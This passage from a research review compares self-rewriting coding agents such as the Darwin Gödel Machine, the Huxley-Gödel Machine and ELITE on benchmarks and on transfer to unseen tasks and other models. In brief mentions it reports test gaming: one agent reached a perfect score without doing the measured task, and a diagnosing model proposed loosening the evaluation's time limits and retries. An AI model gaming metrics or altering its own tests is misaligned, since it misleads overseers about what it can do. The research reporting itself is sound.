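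Free rewriting has also produced clear successes. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. After six failed attempts to improve its model-based solver, Gödel Agent replaced it with an ordinary search program that tries the possible combinations, and accuracy rose to 100%. In other runs it kept the language model and gained more than 10 points by checking answers with code and more than 15 by trying again with additional data. It also added detailed error traces, better logs and parallel optimization to its own improvement code, though nobody measured what those edits contributed.

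The starting agent mattered here too. Weak starting agents gained more and took longer to improve, but none ended up better than Tree of Thought, a published method that explores several lines of reasoning. Yin and colleagues concluded that current models would struggle to invent anything better than the best existing techniques.

### The unrestricted version called a stronger model

The scores given so far come from a version of Gödel Agent that could use only GPT-3.5 to answer questions. Yin and colleagues also tested it without restrictions, and its scores rose sharply. They attribute the increase mainly to the agent's calls to stronger models such as GPT-4o "in some tasks", but do not say which tasks. OpenAI's evaluation repository, *simple evals*, lists scores for GPT-4o on its own, with two system prompts.

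| Benchmark | Gödel Agent, GPT-3.5 only | Gödel Agent, unrestricted | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 80.9 | 90.5 ± 1.8 | 83.4–83.7 |
| MGSM | 64.2 | 90.6 ± 2.0 | 89.9–90.5 |
| MMLU | 70.9 | 87.9 ± 2.2 | 87.2–88.7 |
| GPQA | 34.9 | 55.7 ± 3.1 | 49.9–53.6 |

On MGSM, MMLU and GPQA, the unrestricted agent did about as well as GPT-4o with no special scaffold. On DROP it scored about seven points higher, which could come from the scaffold or from different test questions and prompts. The unrestricted scores cannot count as gains from self-editing, because the base model changed. They show that an agent free to choose its own model may pick a better one, which a developer can also do in a frozen scaffold by changing one line.

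GPT-4o, when asked directly, beat every GPT-3.5 agent on all four benchmarks, and it was already available when both teams ran their searches. The results in this section are useful evidence about the search methods, but they don't show how much a scaffold would add to a model from 2026.

### Transfer to other tasks and models

Hu and colleagues tested their best MGSM agents on other benchmarks without further search. The table shows results for the top MGSM scorer, an agent that assigns roles dynamically. Scores are percent correct, except on DROP, where they are F1.

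| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Agent from MGSM | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 43.6 | 69.5 | +25.9 |
| GSM-Hard (same, with larger numbers) | 18.0 | 31.2 | +13.2 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 78.5 | 81.5 | +3.0 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic) | 89.2 | 91.8 | +2.6 |
| DROP | 65.8 | 70.4 | +4.6 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 62.4 | −3.5 |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 28.6 | −3.0 |

The transfer to GSM8K is impressive, but the two tests are similar because MGSM is a translation of GSM8K problems. On DROP, the agent kept about a third of the lead achieved by a search run on DROP itself. It did worse than the best hand-designed agent on MMLU and GPQA, although another of the three MGSM agents scored 67.0 on MMLU, 1.1 points above the hand-designed agent. A scaffold found on one kind of task can help on similar tasks, but these results give little reason to expect a general improvement.

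To test transfer between models, the researchers ran the three best ARC agents, all found with GPT-3.5, on other base models. The figures are percentages of puzzles solved.

| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-designed agent for each model | 8.0 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
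| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents they found consistently outperform hand-designed ones across models. That holds for GPT-4o, where all three led by at least seven points. But the agent with the best GPT-3.5 score, the one with jumbled feedback, fell slightly behind Self-Refine, a simple hand-written loop, on both Claude models. Dynamic Memory and Refinement did best on all three new models, but a team switching from GPT-3.5 could have learned that only by testing again. The choice of model mattered far more than the scaffold, since replacing GPT-3.5 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised Self-Refine from 6.7% to 39.3%.

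Newer models design agents differently. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) has them design agents for tasks such as software repair. The successful models spent longer on each design and ran the scorer sparingly, while weaker ones settled early on a minimal agent and stopped improving it. Many ignored their time limit until the program cut them off. The better designs cached prompts to save time, searched the code for names mentioned in the problem before the first model call, and reminded the model once to check every requirement before finishing. They didn't use panels of experts or debates.

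## The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies coding agents to coding tasks. They argue that an agent that gets better at fixing bugs in other people's software should also get better at modifying its own. Gödel Agent rewrote its own code to answer exam questions, and getting better at those does not make a program better at rewriting code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also keeps an archive of earlier agents and can return to any of them, which Gödel Agent could not do.

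The starting agent is deliberately simple. Like the small agent that Ren and colleagues used, it has only a shell and an editor that must overwrite a whole file to change it. In the SWE-bench experiment, an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet both solves the tasks and writes the edits to the agent's code. In the Polyglot experiment, OpenAI's smaller o3-mini solves the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the edits.

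### One pass through the loop

Each iteration begins by choosing a parent from the archive. Let αᵢ be agent i's benchmark score, from 0 to 1, and let nᵢ be the number of its children that can still edit code. The program computes a scaled score and a novelty bonus,

sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) and hᵢ = 1 / (1 + nᵢ),

and picks agent i with probability

pᵢ = sᵢhᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼhⱼ.

The S-shaped function sᵢ strongly favours high scorers, while hᵢ lowers the weight of agents that already have many children. Suppose one agent solves 40% of its tasks and another solves 20%, and neither has children. Their weights are 0.27 and 0.047, so the program is nearly six times as likely to pick the stronger one. Once the stronger agent has five working children, its weight drops to 0.045 and the two are about equally likely to be picked. Every agent in the archive can still be picked unless it reaches a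 perfect score.

Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, the patch the parent submitted, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. It proposes one improvement and writes it up as a feature request. In the prompt, the researchers request a general improvement, not a fix for one repository, and give practical advice, such as avoiding endless loops and not forcing the agent to use a particular tool.

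The parent never sees the hidden tests, but o1's request could reveal information about them. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of memorized solutions. But in a side experiment with a different objective, one agent reached a perfect score without doing what the metric was meant to measure. A deployed agent would have no hidden tests for its users' problems, so running this loop after deployment would require another source of diagnoses and scores.

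The parent then handles the feature request like any other coding task, with its own source code as the repository. Its patch creates the child.

Testing proceeds in stages to save money. On SWE-bench, a child first attempts 10 tasks to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140, for a total of 200. On Polyglot, a child that solves over 40% of 10 tasks takes a 50-task test.

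A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. The program discards the rest. In the SWE-bench run, 41 of the 80 children (51.3%) passed this check.

Keeping agents that scored lower than their parents sometimes helped. The best SWE-bench agent's lineage includes two such agents, produced at iterations 4 and 56, so a search that accepted only improvements would have ended that lineage early.

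### What the agent cannot edit

The agent can rewrite its prompts, tools and control code, but not the base model's weights, the benchmark, the rules of the archive or the formula for choosing parents. In the published code, the outer search loop is in a separate file from the coding agent. Zhang and colleagues left this loop fixed because their budget was limited and evolving it too might have taken far more computation.

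The agent also cannot edit the diagnosis step. It carries out improvements that o1 proposes under instructions written by people, so the system is less self-directed than its name suggests. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identify this step as a bottleneck in *Hyperagents*, a follow-up that makes it editable. They ran the original system on two tasks outside coding: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and designing reward functions for a simulated robot. Its median test score over five runs was zero on both. After they adapted the diagnosis instructions to each task by hand, the medians rose to 0.59 and 0.35. The system's performance therefore depended a good deal on the human-written instructions, at least outside coding.

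### Scores after 80 iterations

On SWE-bench Verified, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. When Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best Polyglot agents on all 225 exercises, the first solved 14.2% and the best solved 30.7%.

The full Polyglot result is the more trustworthy of the two headline gains because most of its exercises weren't used in the search. It also allows a rough estimate of how much the gain on the search tasks overstates the agent's improvement. If both agents got the same results on the 50 search tasks in the full test as they did during the search, the best agent solved about 50 of the other 175 exercises (29%) and the starting agent solved about 25 (14%). The gain would then be 24 points on the search tasks and 14 on the rest.

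The SWE-bench figure has no comparable check, because 60 of the 200 tasks guided the search throughout and the other 140 helped to identify the best agent. The tasks also come from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, with 153 from the web framework Django and the rest from Sphinx and Astropy. An agent could gain 30 points on these tasks by getting better at working on Django, although the edits themselves are general. Other teams have since tested the method on unseen tasks.

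The 50.0% is close to the score of OpenHands, a human-designed open-source coding agent that solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In April 2025, OpenHands was the highest-scoring open-source entry whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, though some closed-source agents scored higher. In about two weeks, the search brought a minimal agent to roughly the level of a scaffold that anyone could already download. The experiment didn't include a search that started from OpenHands, so the 30-point gain doesn't show how much a team with a good scaffold would gain.

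On Polyglot, the evolved agent clearly outperformed the human-built agent Aider, whose developer had been testing it against this benchmark for more than a year.

### The edits behind the winning agents

Six edits separate the best SWE-bench agent from the starting agent. They came in this order:

1. The agent checks its patch and tries again if the patch is empty or changes only test files. It makes at most three attempts.
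2. The editor can display a chosen range of lines.
3. The editor replaces an exact piece of text, which must occur only once in the file, instead of overwriting the whole file.
4. When the conversation becomes too long for the model, the agent summarizes the older messages and continues.
5. The agent writes up to three candidate patches, runs the project's existing tests on each, and has a model help to choose the best.
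6. Each new attempt includes the earlier patches and their test results, and the agent asks the model to choose only when the best candidates tie.

These edits would not surprise an engineer who builds coding agents. Two of them repair an editing tool that the researchers had deliberately made crude, and two more make additional model calls on each task. Some of the code is also rough, such as the patch check, which recognizes test folders only at the top level of a repository. A patch that changes only a test file deeper in the project can therefore pass as a real fix.

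The text-replacement edit seems to have mattered a great deal. The agent that introduced it, number 24 in the archive, scored 40.5%, and many later agents descend from it. Zhang and colleagues contrast agent 24 with agent 6, which attempted the same improvement by keeping the command for overwriting files and adding options for changing individual lines or pieces of text. Agent 6 scored only 23.3%, and they cite the gap as evidence that implementation details matter.

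That comparison does not isolate the effect of the editing command. According to the published code changes, agent 6 modified the original editor, while agent 24 modified one that could already display a range of lines. The scores also appear to come from different test sets, since 23.3% corresponds to 14 of 60 tasks and 40.5% to 81 of 200. The choice of editing command may still explain most of the 17-point gap, but other differences between the agents contributed an unknown share.

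The best Polyglot agent ended up with similar features. It makes up to three attempts, runs the tests available in the repository after each, and includes the results in the next prompt. A later edit added the names of failed tests, error messages and a note when an attempt did worse than the one before. The agent's editing tool also gained commands for replacing text, inserting lines and undoing a change.

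One of the Polyglot edits introduced a small defect. It changed the insert command so that new text goes below the given line instead of taking that line's place. The command accepts no line number below 1, so it can no longer add anything above the first line of a file. The defect stayed in the winning version, though the agent can get around it with its other editing commands. A search that selects only by total score will keep a faulty edit whenever the harm is too small to notice or other changes outweigh it.

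Better agents also tended to cost more to run, though some expensive ones did worse than cheaper ones. Three attempts at a task can use about three times as many model calls as one. The 30-point gain is between agents with the same base model but different spending per task, so paying for extra attempts may be enough to get part of it.

### Removing parts of the search

Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions to find out which parts of the method mattered. In the first, the starting agent writes every edit, so improvements to the agents never improve the editing. This is close to Meta Agent Search, which also uses a fixed designer. The second, the greedy version, always modifies the highest-scoring agent. The third has no archive and always modifies the latest agent that still works. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

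| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Fixed modifier | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| *Starting agent* | 20.0 | 14.0 |

Dropping the archive removed nearly all the gain. Without it, every agent after a poor edit builds on that edit, and only 32.5% of the agents generated in that run could still edit code.

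With a fixed modifier, the search still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, though it improved early and then levelled off. Self-reference, meaning that improved agents write later edits, therefore added at most 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot.

The greedy result suggests that an agent's current score is an imperfect guide to how good its descendants will be. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) later reported a similar mismatch between coding scores and the potential for self-improvement. This finding weakens the assumption that an agent that solves more tasks also writes better edits.

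The 10-point gap on the 50-task Polyglot set amounts to five tasks, 19 solved against 14, and each score has a standard error of six or seven points. The 11-point gap on SWE-bench depends less on which tasks happened to be chosen, but a new search could still end at a different score.

Zhang and colleagues checked run-to-run variation only for the full system on Polyglot. Three runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. On 50 tasks, only scores of 38%, 42% and 42% fit those figures, so the headline run was probably the weakest of the three. The search seems to reach this level fairly reliably. But the small spread does not make 40.7% an accurate estimate of success on new tasks, because every run picked its best agent using the same 50 exercises. There are no repeat runs for the reduced versions, so it is unclear how often a fixed modifier would match the full system by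 luck.

The comparison is also complicated by unequal costs. One full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the run with a fixed modifier and the run without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Much of the difference probably comes from testing. A 60-task test costs about $350, so testing the full system's 41 working children would cost around $14,000. The two cheaper runs produced about 26 working children each, which would cost around $9,000 per run to test. The full system also sent more agents to the 200-task test, and its agents used more calls per task.

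The comparison matched the number of iterations but not the spending. For $22,000, a team could run the fixed-modifier search twice and keep the better agent, which would probably narrow the gap somewhat. Extending one run might help less, since its gains had already levelled off. Zhang and colleagues defend the extra expense by arguing that a method that keeps improving is preferable to a cheaper one that stagnates, but a test at equal cost would have supported their case better.

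Polyglot is far cheaper to run. A 60-task test with o3-mini costs about $5, so testing all 80 children would cost at most $400, not counting the model calls that write the edits. At that price, the researchers could have repeated the runs of the reduced versions as well.

### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

The agents were not edited further for the transfer tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the gain in percentage points. SWE-bench results are for the 200-task set, and Polyglot results are for the full benchmark. The first row for each agent repeats its result under the original conditions.

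| Search benchmark | Test benchmark | Base model in the test | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2 | 28.9 | 14.7 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2 | 30.7 | 16.5 |
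| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 | 1.2 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 24.5 | 4.5 |

The agent from the SWE-bench search transferred well. It gained at least 10 points in every test, and on Polyglot it came within two points of the agent that the system had evolved on that benchmark. This is good evidence that its edits were useful beyond Django, since Polyglot exercises are mostly single-file problems in six languages.

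Much of the Darwin Gödel Machine's largest gain, 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, may reflect how poorly the starting agent suited that model. In the starting scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0%, no better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 20.0%, but in the evolved scaffold it led by 9.5 points. The thin starting scaffold was evidently limiting the newer model, perhaps because rewriting a whole file for every change is slow and error-prone.

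The agent from the Polyglot search gained 16.5 points with o3-mini, the model used in its search, but only 1.3 and 1.2 with the two Claude models. The Claude gains are about three exercises each out of 225, well within the margin of error. On SWE-bench, also with a Claude model, the agent gained 4.5 points, or nine tasks out of 200, which could also be chance. Its edits may have made up for particular weaknesses of o3-mini. For example, the Claude models might already have been running tests and correcting their work within a single attempt, so repeated attempts would add less.

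Zhang and colleagues conclude from the Polyglot figures that the improvements carry over between models. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary from the company that developed the system with Clune's laboratory, also describes the improvements as broadly transferable. The results support that description for the SWE-bench agent but offer little support for it for the Polyglot agent. Changing the model can also make a large difference by itself. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the unmodified starting agent solved 35.6% of Polyglot, more than the evolved agent solved with o3-mini after 80 iterations.

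To test transfer between programming languages, the researchers ran a search on only the Python exercises in Polyglot and tried the resulting agent on the other languages. It did slightly better on Python than the agent from the full search and somewhat worse on the other languages, but it still clearly beat both the starting agent and Aider on them. This transfer is expected, because the edits to the file editor and the retry loop are not specific to Python.

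As with the earlier systems, freezing the best agent would keep its measured gain, but only a new test can show whether the gain holds with a different base model. The SWE-bench scaffold would have become more useful to a team that switched from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the Polyglot scaffold would have been almost useless to a team that switched from o3-mini to either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models have allowed simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, but they expect advanced tools, parallel attempts and external memory to matter on harder tasks because a model cannot supply these by itself.

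## Later self-rewriting coding agents and tests on unseen benchmarks

Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, four later systems have coding agents edit their own source code, but they use different methods to choose which edits to build on. Several of their developers also tested the finished agents on benchmarks that weren't used in the search. Those tests are a better guide to how much of a gain would remain in ordinary use.

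### Four ways to decide which edits to build on

Because an agent's own score is an imperfect guide to its descendants, Wang and colleagues built the Huxley-Gödel Machine to judge an agent by both. The program pools the results of an agent and all its descendants. If they have passed S task attempts and failed F, the agent's pooled score is

S / (S + F).

Suppose agent A has solved 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants 10 of 40, while agent B has solved 4 of 10 and its descendants 30 of 50 (these figures are invented). A is the better parent by its own score, but B leads by 57% to 32% when each agent's results are pooled with its descendants'. To choose a parent, the program draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near its pooled score and picks the agent with the highest number. Agents with few results have wide distributions, so they are still chosen sometimes.

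The Huxley machine also tests agents one task at a time and can drop an agent after a few failures, while the Darwin machine runs each working child on a fixed batch of tasks. The Huxley machine adds a new agent only when N^0.6 is at least the number of agents so far, where N is the number of task attempts, so 800 attempts allow about 55 agents.

Wang and colleagues checked how well each measure predicted the best score that an agent's descendants later reached. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the pooled score correlated at 0.78 with that outcome, compared with 0.28 for the Darwin machine's measure. These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the two correlations are much closer, at 0.51 and 0.41.

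*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley search but changes the evidence behind each edit. In the earlier systems, an edit starts from one agent's failure on one task. The Mendel machine can also compare the same agent's attempts at two tasks, which helps to separate a recurring fault from an accident, or compare agents from two different lines on the same task. If one of those agents succeeded, the failing agent tries to reproduce the behaviour that made the difference in its own code. To make these comparisons possible, the program gives extra weight to tasks that some agent has already failed.

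A simplified model explains why this might work. An agent has L features, d of which are faulty, and each task needs k of them to be right, so the chance of solving a task is ((L − d)/L)^k. After one failure, any of the k features could be at fault. If two failures have a common cause, it must be among the features that both tasks need, so an edit is more likely to target a real fault. Liu and colleagues also ran simulations in which the Mendel machine beat the others, but they chose the size of its advantage in diagnosis themselves. When they set that advantage to zero, it did no better than the Huxley machine. Only the benchmark experiments can show whether the comparisons help real agents.

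Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, put a cheaper filter in front of the benchmark. In their system, SIFT, a language model acts as a judge: it reads the source code of two agents and names the one more likely to perform well, without seeing any tasks or results. Each new agent faces up to ten of the strongest existing ones. The program then fits a strength θ to every agent so that the chance of i beating j is

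θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

SIFT chooses an agent as a parent with probability proportional to exp(−r − q) / (1 + v), where r is the agent's rank by judged strength, q is its rank by benchmark accuracy (the best agent has rank 0 in each), and v is the number of times it has been a parent. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while a test of o3-mini on 50 Polyglot exercises costs about $6. SIFT still runs such tests, but the search can build on a promising agent before that agent's test results arrive.

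ELITE, a method Ren and colleagues published in November 2026, runs no benchmark tasks during the search. In each round, the base model reads the agent's source code and proposes seven improvements. The agent then implements each one in a separate copy of itself. Scripts discard copies that fail to compile, cannot load their tools or change forbidden files. The agent reviews the rest, shortlists one to three compatible copies, and rewrites their improvements as a single new version. This version replaces the old one if it passes further checks, such as whether every tool call receives a response.

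The small agent's repaired shell tool came from such a merge. One copy reported exit codes but timed out on long output, and another handled long output but didn't report exit codes.

The scripts test only whether the agent runs, but they are essential. Without them, three ELITE runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash ended with average scores of 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, 51.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 45.3% on Polyglot, all below the starting agent's scores.

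### Scores in the original experiments

On the benchmarks used for the search, the Huxley machine's lead over the Darwin machine is small. Wang and colleagues gave each method 800 task attempts and the same starting agent. On the 60 Verified tasks, the Darwin machine rose from 40.0% to 53.3% and the Huxley machine to 56.7%, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot, the Darwin machine rose from 20.3% to 27.1% and the Huxley machine to 30.5%. The Huxley machine's advantage in computing time is much clearer. It used 517 allocated CPU-hours on Verified against the Darwin machine's 1,231, and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot.

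The Mendel machine outperformed the Huxley machine by more on Polyglot than on Verified. Liu and colleagues allowed 200 task attempts and used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model. On Polyglot, the Huxley machine raised the success rate from 50.8% to 77.9%, and the Mendel machine raised it to 93.2%. On Verified, the Huxley machine raised the rate from 68.3% to 73.3%, and the Mendel machine raised it to 78.3%, a lead of three tasks.

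The Polyglot result is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues' system scored 79.7% without comparisons across tasks and 74.6% without comparisons across lines, while the Huxley machine, which makes neither comparison, scored 77.9%. Either kind alone therefore seems to add almost nothing, but the two together add 15 points. They may work only in combination, or the full system may have had a lucky search. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could run few repeat searches.

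SIFT has a stronger Polyglot result because Fu and colleagues report scores on all 225 exercises but used only 50 in the search. With o3-mini, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 35.1%, and three repeat runs ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. The Darwin machine had reached 30.7% with the same base model, but its edits came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and SIFT's came from GPT-5-mini, so part of the difference may come from the editing model. A SIFT run without the judge reached 29.8%.

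Fu and colleagues also claim a narrow win over the Huxley machine with a small Qwen model, 31.1% to 30.5%. That comparison seems to mix two test sets, because 30.5% is not a possible score on 225 exercises (68 successes give 30.2% and 69 give 30.7%) but matches 18 successes out of 59.

On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 long command-line tasks, high search scores did not reliably carry over to the full benchmark. The starting agent solved 14 of the 50 tasks used in the search. The top scorer from a search with the judge and the top scorer from one without it both solved 19, a gain of ten percentage points. Fu and colleagues then ran the chosen agents three times on all 89 tasks. The two top scorers averaged 28.1% and 29.2%, no better than the starting agent's 29.2%. The judge's preferred agent, which had solved 18 tasks in the search, averaged 36.7%.

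The code explains part of this. The top scorer from the judged search had a new routine for checking its work and trying again, but the routine was off by default. Its rewritten shell tool also started a new session for every command, although it was described as keeping one open. The judge found both problems by reading the code. A benchmark score could not reveal either, and the best score among many candidates is partly luck. Each condition had only one search, so this is stronger evidence against trusting the top search score than for trusting the judge.

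During the Polyglot runs, the model that diagnosed failures occasionally suggested longer time limits or more retries in the evaluation software, which would have raised scores by changing the test. Fu and colleagues blocked such edits by restricting which files an agent could modify.

### Tests on unseen benchmarks

The fullest comparison comes from the experiment by Ren and colleagues in which the Huxley machine's gains on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks nearly vanished on 50 tasks from Verified and 50 from Polyglot. They also ran the Darwin machine and ELITE. The Huxley and Darwin machines used the Pro results to guide their searches, but ELITE did not. The table gives the starting success rate in percent and each method's change in percentage points. The DeepSeek figures average three complete searches per method. With Qwen, ELITE had three searches and the others had one each.

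| Base model | Benchmark | Starting agent | Darwin | Huxley | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro | 60.0 | +26.7 | +28.3 | +25.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 64.0 | −0.7 | +1.3 | +9.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Polyglot | 64.0 | −1.3 | +0.7 | +5.3 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | SWE-bench Pro | 33.3 | +16.7 | +15.0 | +12.3 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | SWE-bench Verified | 48.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 | +8.7 |
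| Qwen-3.7-Plus | Polyglot | 50.0 | 0.0 | +8.0 | +11.3 |

With DeepSeek, the Darwin and Huxley machines made large gains on Pro and essentially none on Verified and Polyglot. Most of the gain on Pro probably does not depend on fitting the agents to the 60 tasks that guided the search, because ELITE gained almost as much on those tasks without using any results from them. For ELITE, Pro was as unseen as the other two benchmarks, although the researchers could see its Pro scores while they developed the method. The starting agent may have had faults that lowered DeepSeek's scores much more on Pro than on Verified and Polyglot, leaving less to repair on those two.

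ELITE's better transfer is fairly consistent across searches. Its three DeepSeek agents scored 72% to 74% on Verified, above the Huxley machine's 62% to 68%. On Polyglot they scored 68% to 72%, against 64% to 66%. But repeating the search does not remove the uncertainty from using the same 50 tasks every time. ELITE's average gain on Polyglot is fewer than three exercises, and the paper gives only one starting score per benchmark, with no measure of its spread. If the starting agent failed two Polyglot exercises by chance, every method's gain there is four points too high.

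Ren and colleagues suggest that repeated selection on one benchmark favors edits that help only on that benchmark. Their results with reduced versions of ELITE offer only limited support for this. One version made a single edit per round without using benchmark scores. It reached 81.7% on Pro but stayed at its starting score of 64.0% on both other benchmarks. Another version used SIFT-style judging to pick one of seven copies, also without benchmark scores, and its Polyglot result fell to 46.0%. A third version, which chose the copy with the best score on 30 Pro tasks, reached 91.7% on Pro and gained six points on Verified but lost two on Polyglot.

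Each of these versions had only one search, so the individual figures are rough. But avoiding benchmark scores was clearly not enough to make the edits useful elsewhere. The number of copies also mattered. With three per round instead of seven, ELITE averaged 61.3% on Polyglot over three searches, slightly below the starting agent.

The Qwen results are also evidence against a general rule. In those results, the Huxley machine gained six points on Verified and eight on Polyglot, and ELITE led it by 2.7 and 3.3 points, each equivalent to less than two tasks. The Darwin machine gained on Verified but not on Polyglot.

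All the comparisons between these systems come from developers of a new method, who have little incentive to get the best out of its rivals. This concern is weaker for ELITE's comparison with the Huxley machine, since five of ELITE's authors also worked on that system. The search budgets were unequal, but ELITE's searches were the cheapest, at about $8 each with DeepSeek, compared with $30 for the Huxley machine and $45 for the Darwin machine.

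### The Huxley machine's mixed record

Three teams have tested agents from the Huxley machine on unseen tasks. Wang and colleagues reported the GPT-5 mini result, Ren and colleagues included the next two models in their comparison, and Liu and colleagues tested the last. Gains are in percentage points over the starting agent.

| Base model | Search tasks | Gain on search tasks | Gains on unseen tasks |
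|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | SWE-bench Verified, all 500 | 8.2 | SWE-bench Lite 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro, 60 | 28.3 | Verified 1.3, Polyglot 0.7 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | SWE-bench Pro, 60 | 15.0 | Verified 6.0, Polyglot 8.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot, about 60 | 27.1 | Pro −3.4, Multilingual 1.6 |

SWE-bench Lite is another selection from the original SWE-bench, and Wang and colleagues removed the 93 of its 300 tasks that also appear in Verified. On the remaining 207, the success rate rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, or about 11 tasks, so the agent kept roughly two thirds of its gain on Verified. This was the easiest of the transfer tests because the new tasks closely resembled the old ones. The search was also much larger, with 8,000 attempts on 500 tasks, which should make it harder to gain from edits that help on only a few tasks.

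Wang and colleagues call the evolved agent human-level because it matched SWE-agent, the best human-designed agent with officially checked results on Lite. With GPT-5 mini on the unseen tasks, SWE-agent scored 39.6%, solving one task fewer than the evolved agent. The evolved agent scored 48.8% with GPT-5, and it topped the leaderboard of the newer SWE-bench-Live with 27.0%. Wang and colleagues give no score for the starting agent in either of these last two tests, so neither result measures a gain from self-editing.

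Liu and colleagues tested the opposite direction from Ren and colleagues, running the search on Polyglot and then testing the frozen agents on subsets of SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, a collection of repository tasks in nine programming languages. The Huxley agent did slightly worse than the starting agent on Pro and slightly better on Multilingual. The Mendel agent rose from 16.7% to 26.7% on Pro and from 41.7% to 55.0% on Multilingual.

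Those gains are about a quarter and a third of the Mendel agent's 42.4 points on Polyglot. The percentages are consistent with 60 tasks per benchmark, which would mean gains of six and eight tasks from a single search. The gains are still encouraging, because Polyglot exercises are small and the new tasks come from whole projects. The Mendel machine used benchmark results throughout its search, so here too, selecting on one benchmark did not prevent gains from transferring to another.

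### Gains with a different base model

Liu and colleagues also took the agents that had evolved on 60 Verified tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the base model and ran them on the same tasks with two DeepSeek models. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Base model | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (used in the search) | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
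| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0 | 70.0 | 75.0 |

The gains were larger with the new models than with the one used in the search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern in the Darwin machine's tests, probably for a similar reason. In the starting scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved far fewer tasks than the small Qwen model, which suggests that something in the scaffold suited DeepSeek badly. The edits fixed enough of this to bring it close to Qwen's level, but not above it. The experiment also reused the tasks that guided the search, so it tested new models but not new problems.

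The Mendel agent from the Polyglot search solved 96.9% of the full benchmark with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without the starting agent's result, we can't tell how much of that score comes from the scaffold.

Fu and colleagues found that SIFT's best Polyglot agents also improved GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4-mini. Ren and colleagues swapped scaffolds between DeepSeek and Qwen. The ELITE scaffold from a DeepSeek search did better with Qwen on all three benchmarks than the other two methods' DeepSeek scaffolds. The ELITE scaffold from a Qwen search came first or second on each benchmark when run with DeepSeek.

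### How early the gains arrive

Ren and colleagues traced one DeepSeek run step by step. Its score on Pro rose from 60.0% to 81.7% in the second of ten rounds, after the proposal step had failed in the first. The remaining eight rounds added only 5.0 points, or three tasks, and two of the four updates in those rounds lowered the score.

In the second round, seven separate copies of the agent each received one of the proposed repairs. Six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, up at least 16 points from the starting agent's 60.0%, and the other fell to 3.3%. The merged version did no better than the best single copy. The six gains could not all add up, because together they would take the agent past 100%. Several repairs may have removed the same obstacle, or the starting agent's score may have been somewhat low by chance.

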